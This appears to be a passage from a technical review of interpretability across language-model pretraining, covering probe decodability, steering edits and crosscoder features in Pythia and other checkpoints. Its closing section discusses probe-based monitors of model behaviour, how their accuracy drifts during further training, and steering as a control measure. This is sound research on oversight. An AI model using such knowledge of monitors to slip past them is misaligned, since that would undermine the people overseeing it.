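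This intervention shows that the output layer's learning rate can change when a model expresses information. It doesn't isolate the output layer, because the gradients that train the hidden states pass through that layer, so changing its learning rate also changes the hidden states. The shorter warmup had a similar effect on the gap, which at step 512 was smaller than in the model whose output layer had the highest learning rate.

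The measure of expression may also exaggerate the early gap. A model might give "the" a probability of 5% and spread 60% over thousands of rare words. It would count as predicting a frequent word because "the" is its highest-scoring token, even though most of the probability is on rare words. Adding up the probabilities in each class would be fairer. Each condition also had only one run. The output layer holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

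### Dates that are too late and dates that are too early

With a threshold of 90% on the simple set, the probe can decode the subject's number from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states by step 512, while the model's choices show agreement only at a later checkpoint. The behavioural date is too late if it is meant to show when the hidden states first encoded number, because it also includes the time the model took to overcome its bias towards frequent verbs and align its hidden states with the output layer.

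The probe's date may be too early if it is meant to show when the model could use number to choose a verb. The probe has its own offset and, like the OLMo 3 probes, learns from labelled examples. It can also succeed by using information that is easier to get than the subject's number.

A separate experiment on Pythia-410M shows how this can happen. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to sentences with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They measured decodability as selectivity, with control labels tied to the last word, and dated each change to its steepest rise on a logarithmic scale of training steps. Decodability, averaged over layers, rose most steeply around step 297, while accuracy on a separate set of agreement sentences did so around step 1,414.

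However, a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb predicted the verb's number with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. This is probably because the last word is often a noun of the opposite number. The random-label control doesn't remove this cue, because the cue follows a consistent rule. The probe passed 84.7% at some point in roughly the first 1,000 steps, by the end of which it had reached 93%. Its steepest rise may therefore mark when the last word's number became decodable, and the gap between the model representing the subject's number and showing agreement in its behaviour could be much shorter than the two dates suggest.

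The choice of layer also affects the date. He et al. probed only the last hidden state, whereas *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probe results for the best layer and the last layer of Pythia-1.4B changed differently during training.

Comparing finished models of different sizes can indirectly test how much the output layer holds back an ability. Linear probes can track how decodable the answers are for 27 subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU in eight families of open-weight models. Where accuracy jumps sharply from one model size to the next, decodability tends to change between the same sizes, although the pattern varies between families and is weaker where accuracy improves smoothly. If the output layer were the main obstacle, accuracy could jump without any such change. The results fit the view that the delay it causes matters mostly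 early in training. They can't show when the delay happens, because the onset of decoding here means the first layer where the answer becomes decodable, not the first training step.

### Whether the model uses the probe's direction

He and colleagues did not test whether the model's verb choice depends on the direction that their probe reads. Such a test would be unusually simple, because only the output layer comes after the last hidden state. Moving the hidden state a distance a along a direction u of length one changes the margin by exactly

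Δm = a · u · (w_are − w_is)

If the probe's direction is at right angles to the difference between the two output rows, the change is zero, however accurate the probe is. Calculating the change at every checkpoint would show when the probe's direction began to affect the choice. Unlike an ablation, this calculation would work even at step 512, when the model was at chance.

They did remove eight other directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000. They found these directions by analysing the output layer and chose the ones that contributed most to the correct verb's margin under the final output layer. Removing them took away at most 1% of the hidden state's length but lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 50.0%. The model's choices at step 1,000 therefore depended on information along these directions, but the probe may have decoded grammatical number from different ones.

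Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the probe's own direction. They measured how much of the gradient of the next-token loss lies along the directions of a probe, compared with random directions and with the control probe. For agreement, this measure first peaked around step 357, close to the steepest rise in decodability. A gradient along a direction means a small change along it would affect some prediction, but not necessarily the choice of verb. Wang and colleagues warn against citing the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

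Interventions earlier in the network show that the models do use the subject's number once they have learned agreement. Yao and colleagues ablated individual attention heads and patched them between sentences that differ only in the subject's number. At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B carried most of the number information to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier was the most important. In the fully trained model, ablating a single direction in that head's output removed about 71% of the preference for the correct verb.

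They found that direction by optimising its effect on the output, so it may not match the direction a probe would find. None of the eleven models they studied had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, although accuracy changed little in between. An intervention based on the finished model could therefore miss the mechanism that handled agreement at step 2,000.

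## Steering along probe directions at successive checkpoints

The interventions on subject-verb agreement covered only a few checkpoints, and none moved the hidden state along the direction used by He and colleagues' probe. Two studies from 2026 made this kind of edit at several points in Pythia's training, with seemingly contradictory results. One edit changed almost nothing at any checkpoint, while the other corrected most of a model's errors by the end of training.

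### Unit-length edits in six models

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. One of the four prompt families varied only the answer format. The others added misleading surface cues, an answer the model already favoured, or related but wrong material.

For each model, checkpoint and family, Xun fitted a logistic probe for the target variable. The intervention added the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length one, to the hidden state at the layer chosen for the probe:

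h ← h + ŵ

The effect e is the average change in the answer's margin, which is the answer's score minus the highest score of any other token. Xun compared it with the effects of random directions of the same length at the same layer:

z = (e − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects, and a z between −2 and 2 counts as no effect.

The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own margins separated the examples much worse. In the largest model, the margin's AUROC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the end.

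Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The table shows z at five of the eight checkpoints, including all five values beyond ±2.

| Parameters | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.59 | −0.13 | −0.95 | +0.55 | −0.60 |
| 410 million | −0.83 | −2.65 | +0.25 | +1.17 | +1.22 |
| 1 billion | −1.81 | −0.57 | +1.21 | +0.13 | +0.97 |
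| 2.8 billion | −2.68 | −2.48 | −0.91 | +0.72 | −0.56 |
| 6.9 billion | −1.88 | −0.55 | +0.80 | +0.70 | +0.45 |
| 12 billion | −0.12 | −2.43 | +2.49 | +1.04 | −0.56 |

If the 48 tests were independent, about two would fall outside the limits by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. The single positive result, in the largest model at step 8,000, is therefore weak evidence of an effect. The early negative results are more convincing because all 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are below zero. Moving the hidden state towards the answer apparently made the answer slightly less likely. This is still a causal effect, so the outputs depended somewhat on the probe's direction.

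Xun had also preregistered two hypotheses about onset, and the results for both were indeterminate. The first was that the onset step changes systematically with model size. The estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was that development follows a consistent trend over training. Three of the six sizes showed a significant trend, which is not a majority. Xun's explanation is that decodability, output and steering develop on separate timetables, so no single onset can describe all of them.

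Xun adds that outputs become informative later in larger models, but the figures don't support this. At step 32,000, the margin's AUROC was 0.875 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.791 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The 1-billion-parameter model reached only 0.711 by the end of training.

### What a null result on one direction leaves open

Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The study could not have detected anything earlier than decodability, because the probes were already at their ceiling at the first checkpoint. Since it did not include Pythia's earlier public checkpoints, the high scores could reflect either learning in the first 1,000 steps or information that was already decodable at step 0. The lag between decodability and causal use also could not be measured, because steering never began to work reliably.

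The edit's fixed length is another difficulty. In the largest model, the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. An edit of length one is 26 times the typical component at the first checkpoint and less than half the typical component at the last. The early edits may have done harm simply because they pushed the hidden state far outside its normal range.

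Xun divides the effect of the edit by the typical component C and finds a final ratio of at most 0.11% in the three largest models. Xun takes this to mean that the models use the variable less and less even as they represent it more strongly, but the ratio can't show that. If the margin changes by b for each unit of movement along the direction, the component normally contributes about b × C to the margin, whereas Xun's ratio is b / C. When C doubles and b stays the same, the contribution doubles but the ratio halves.

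Still, the direction Xun tested seems to have little influence at that layer, unless the response is strongly nonlinear. The largest effect in any model was 0.016, and multiplying this by 2.16 gives only 0.035. These measurements are noisy, since random edits typically changed the margin by about 0.03 in the two largest models.

The network might still use the variable along a different direction. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, v + n and n, where v is the variable and n is unrelated noise. A probe can recover v exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). If the next layer uses their sum, v + 2n, the output depends on v. But moving the hidden state along the probe's direction raises one number as much as it lowers the other, so the sum doesn't change. Moving it along (1, 0), the direction between the average hidden states for two values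 of v, would change the output.

Studies of finished models suggest that such mismatches are common. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into sparse features and compared the features used by a probe for truthful and deceptive answers with the features the model's output was sensitive to. Ablating features found in both sets changed the model's answers much more often than ablating the same number of features used only by the probe. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering works best for concepts that can be read through the model's own output layer. In five models, how well a concept could be read this way had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect.

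Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same pattern in a weaker form. The preregistered rules required at least three sizes for any verdict stronger than "weak". Xun's checkpoints could also miss short-lived effects, since there are none between steps 2,000 and 4,000. In teys7007's *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, which has a checkpoint every 50 steps, accuracy on one task dropped temporarily and reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

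### Duplicated weights in Pythia-2.8B

A checkpoint may not contain the weights that its label indicates. Before running any tests, Xun computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of each checkpoint's weights and required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. The standard release of Pythia-2.8B failed this check.

William Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the problem through five generations of uploads. The latest standard version offers the weights both as a single file and split over several files. The single file is the same at every checkpoint and closely resembles the final weights of a sister model, which Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, released as trained on deduplicated text. The split files change from step to step, but they are copies of the sister model's weights at the same steps. In an older upload, every checkpoint was a copy of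 one final checkpoint.

A researcher who loaded the single file would find the same probe accuracy at every step and date the representation to step 0. The problem with the split files is harder to notice because they give a plausible training curve for the wrong model. Hashes within one model all differ, so comparing them would not reveal this problem. Researchers also need to compare them with the hashes of related models.

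EleutherAI was correcting the files when Li wrote. The two oldest generations had no noticeable problems, but using their files in place of the damaged ones brings in a different training run. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-2.8B* lists models in that older series with different batch sizes, so the same step label can stand for a different number of weight updates. Xun used a version that passed the check.

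### Remembering which task belongs to which name

Ravulapalli and Chadha, in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, left Pythia-2.8B out for this reason. They studied prompts that pair nouns with single-word tasks, such as "printer: inspect" and "ladder: paint". After a block of distracting tokens, each prompt ends with "The task for printer is:". The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't answer from facts it learned in training.

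They and Abhinav Hari had already tested finished models on this task. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) found that a probe could often decode the right task when the model gave a wrong one. Across 14 models, the probe was right on these errors 19.6 percentage points more often than a random guess among the eight listed tasks would be. Changing only the noun in the final question usually changed the probe's answer to the new noun's task, which rules out a probe that merely detects which tasks the prompt mentions or which came last.

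The intervention at successive checkpoints moved the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards another:

h ← h + ½‖h‖ · u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and u is a unit vector, built from the probe's weights, that points from the model's answer to the target answer. The target was the true answer in one version and the answer the probe decoded in another. The second version requires no knowledge of the true answer, and it made no edit when the probe agreed with the model. The table shows how many of the model's errors each version corrected, with six pairs in each prompt.

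| Model | Step | Errors | Towards the true answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

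In Pythia-1.4B, editing towards the probe's answer corrected 1% of errors at step 1,000, 19% at step 8,000 and 64% at the end of training. This increase may not mean that the model gradually came to use what the probe decodes.

### A better target or a stronger response

Most of the growth between step 8,000 and the end of training probably came from the probe. Editing towards the true answer corrected 80% of Pythia-1.4B's errors at step 8,000 and 89% at the end, so the model's response to a correct edit hardly changed.

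The table also gives a minimum for how often the probe was wrong. The two edits are identical when the probe decodes the true answer, so they can give different results only when it is wrong. At step 8,000, it must therefore have been wrong on at least 239 − 56 = 183 of the 298 errors. At the end, the minimum is 67 of 271.

Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that these totals can't separate the quality of the target from the model's response to it, but they also report how often the probe was right on Pythia-1.4B's errors in a separate set of trials, which allows a rough estimate. If only correct targets lead to corrections, the share of errors corrected should be close to the rate at which the probe is right multiplied by the rate at which the model follows the target.

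| Step | Probe right on errors | Corrected by the true answer | Product | Corrected by the probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 23% | 80% | 18% | 19% |
| 143,000 | 83% | 89% | 74% | 64% |

On this estimate, the benefit grew up to step 8,000 because the model became far more responsive to edits, while the probe did not improve. After that, the benefit grew mostly because the probe improved, since the response changed little. The comparison is inexact because the trials, and perhaps the layers, differ. In Pythia-6.9B, the response to the true answer kept rising, from 46% at step 8,000 to 87%, so the probe's improvement may explain less of the later growth there.

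The edit's effect on correct answers also suggests that the probe was poor at step 8,000. When the researchers applied the edit to all 400 trials, Pythia-1.4B's accuracy fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. If the edit corrected 56 errors, it must also have made about 63 of the 102 correct answers wrong. The edit changes a correct answer only if the probe disagrees with it, so the probe was wrong each time. At the end of training, the same procedure raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

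The model's response to edits towards the true answer doesn't show when causal use began either. The model could be steered long before it performed well by itself. At step 8,000, the edit could correct 80% of its errors, but without the edit it answered only about a quarter of the prompts correctly, and guessing among the listed tasks would give 17%. An edit half as long as the hidden state, pointing towards "inspect", may raise the score for "inspect" without involving the mechanism that links tasks to nouns. The random edits rule out only general disturbance as an explanation.

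### Decodable errors without lost information

When a probe succeeds on a model's errors, the information might seem to have been lost between the hidden state and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the last hidden state R equal Z. The output layer gives the two answers the scores

S = (0, Z − 2)

If Z is 0, the scores are 0 and −2. If Z is 1, they are 0 and −1. The model chooses answer 0 both times, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1, and a probe on R gives the right answer in all of those cases. But the second score is also enough to determine Z, so no information is lost before the model picks the highest score.

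In terms of the remaining uncertainty about Z, where Ẑ is the model's choice,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

In the example, the first two quantities are zero and the last is one bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the whole gap from R to Ẑ. To learn whether the output layer loses information, researchers have to compare R with S. The constant preference for singular verbs in early Pythia models could produce the same kind of gap.

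Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison in Pythia-1.4B. They fitted one decoder to the last hidden state and another to the scores of the 25 possible answers, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On the model's errors at the end of training, the log loss of the decoder on the scores was 0.007 lower, with a 95% interval that extended well to both sides of zero. At step 1,000, it was 1.8 lower. Because the hidden state determines the scores, an ideal decoder could never do worse with the hidden state, so the early result must come from the fitting.

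The late result is not strong evidence that the scores contain everything either. The hidden-state decoder was right on 14% of the errors and the score decoder on 18%, while guessing at random among the six listed tasks would give 17%. Both were fitted on only 20 examples per answer and tested on new wording. They recovered so little that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in information between the hidden state and the scores.

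Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared onsets in a separate implementation covering every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The model's accuracy passed its threshold at a step about 15% later than the probe's did, with an interval from 21% earlier to 63% later. They conclude that the data do not support a difference in onset. The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset could be earlier. A clear gap in accuracy did develop, with the probe rising to 97% and the model only to 61%.

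### Why the two interventions gave different results

Both studies tested Pythia-6.9B at step 143,000, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. Xun's edit had a z of 0.45, while the other study's edit towards the true answer corrected 159 of 182 errors. The two interventions had little in common.

| | Xun | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | 1 | half the length of the hidden state |
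| Direction | one probe direction for each set of prompts | from the model's answer towards the target answer |
| Measured result | average change in the answer's margin | share of errors corrected |

The length of the edit probably matters. In the decoder comparison, the correct answer's score trailed the winning score by a median of 1.6 on Pythia-1.4B's errors at the end of training. Xun's largest effect was 0.016. The tasks differ, but if effects grew in proportion to length, an edit would have to be about a hundred times as long to close such a gap. However, Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, without listing the strengths.

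The directions differ too, although both come from probe weights. In the pairing task, the edit raises the target's score and lowers the score of the leading answer. Each target is a word the model can output, so the probe's direction for "inspect" may overlap with the output layer's row for "inspect". Xun's probe separates two classes of prompts, and its direction may have no such connection to the tokens being scored. Applying both edits to both sets of prompts, at several matched lengths, would show which of these differences matters.

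At step 1,000, however, the results for Pythia-1.4B agree with Xun's. Even an edit towards the true answer corrected only 9 of 324 errors, compared with 5 for a random direction.

### When anger becomes steerable

Steering can also start to work later than the behaviour it is meant to produce. She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogues so it could respond to prompts. To find a direction for anger, they collected hidden states for pairs of short scenarios, one about anger and one about another emotion, and took the main direction in which the pairs differed. They added this direction to the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the anger in the model's replies.

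Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger when prompted normally before then. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less reliably. On four sets of exam-style questions, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy early in training. It first raised accuracy at 65% of training for one set and between 90% and 99% for the others.

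These dates are ambiguous in the same way as the pairing results, because She and colleagues estimated a new direction at every checkpoint. Until about 48% of the way through training, the direction for anger resembled noise. The later onset may therefore mark when their method could first find a good direction rather than when the model could first respond to one.

The date at which a representation appears to become steerable also depends on the strength of the edit and the number of layers edited. In the finished chat model, adding a direction for happiness to seven layers barely changed the tone of a reply. Adding it to eleven layers at the same strength made the reply gushingly happy, and a stronger edit to fifteen layers produced repetitive nonsense. A researcher who had edited only seven layers could have concluded that happiness never became steerable.

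### Tracking the importance of individual features

Instead of steering along one direction, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for features that contribute to subject-verb agreement and compared their importance at different checkpoints. They used crosscoders, which extend sparse autoencoders to several networks or checkpoints at once. A crosscoder combines the hidden states x_c from all the checkpoints c into one list of features f, most of them zero for any given token, and rebuilds each hidden state from that list:

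f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + d_c

The matrices E_c and D_c differ between checkpoints. The same feature can therefore lie along a different direction at each one.

To measure a feature's importance, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

This change is the feature's indirect effect, IE. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

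RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means the feature matters mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters mainly at the later one. With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total. Because m is continuous, a feature can have a measurable effect even when the model's accuracy is at chance.

In Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints after about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000). A feature that detects words ending in "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The model's accuracy was already above 90% by step 2,000 and changed little afterwards, so the features that supported its answers continued to change after it learned the task. Yao and colleagues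 found a similar turnover in the attention heads.

The shares don't show how important a feature is overall. Effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give the same shares as effects ten times as large, although the researchers reduced this problem by selecting features with large effects. They estimated the effects from gradients and checked the estimates by ablating the most important features one at a time. The ratio of the actual effects between checkpoints had a rank correlation with RelIE mostly above 0.9. With three checkpoints, the method can only place the preposition feature's rise between steps 2,000 and 143,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which also applied crosscoders to checkpoints, found that most features began to form around one point in training and more complex ones later.

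### Monitoring and control

Xun suggests that early decodability is enough for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. A monitor doesn't have to read a direction that the model uses. If a probe reliably detects that a prompt asks for something dangerous, it can raise an alarm whatever the later layers do with that information.

Predicting the model's behaviour is harder. In Xun's largest model at step 1,000, the probe was nearly perfect while the model's output was close to chance, so the probe's reading said little about what the model would answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues found a way around this in finished models. They gave each answer the score

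c = +p if the probe and the model agree, −p if they disagree

where p is the probe's confidence. This score detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, raising the AUROC by 0.079 on average over 16 models. The probe's confidence alone raised it by only 0.003. The advantage over the entropy of the model's answer probabilities was 0.025 and could be due to chance, so a monitor that needs no probe may work about as well.

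A monitor must also stay accurate as training continues. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through further training on programming tasks, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86% to 71%. With a probe refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79%, so about half of the 15-point loss came from keeping an outdated probe.

To be useful for control, an edit has to change the output as intended and leave good answers alone. It can do this even if the unedited model never uses the edited direction, but its success depends on the quality of the answer it steers towards. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight finished models towards the probe's answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers became wrong. When they steered towards the true answer instead, no correct answer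 changed.
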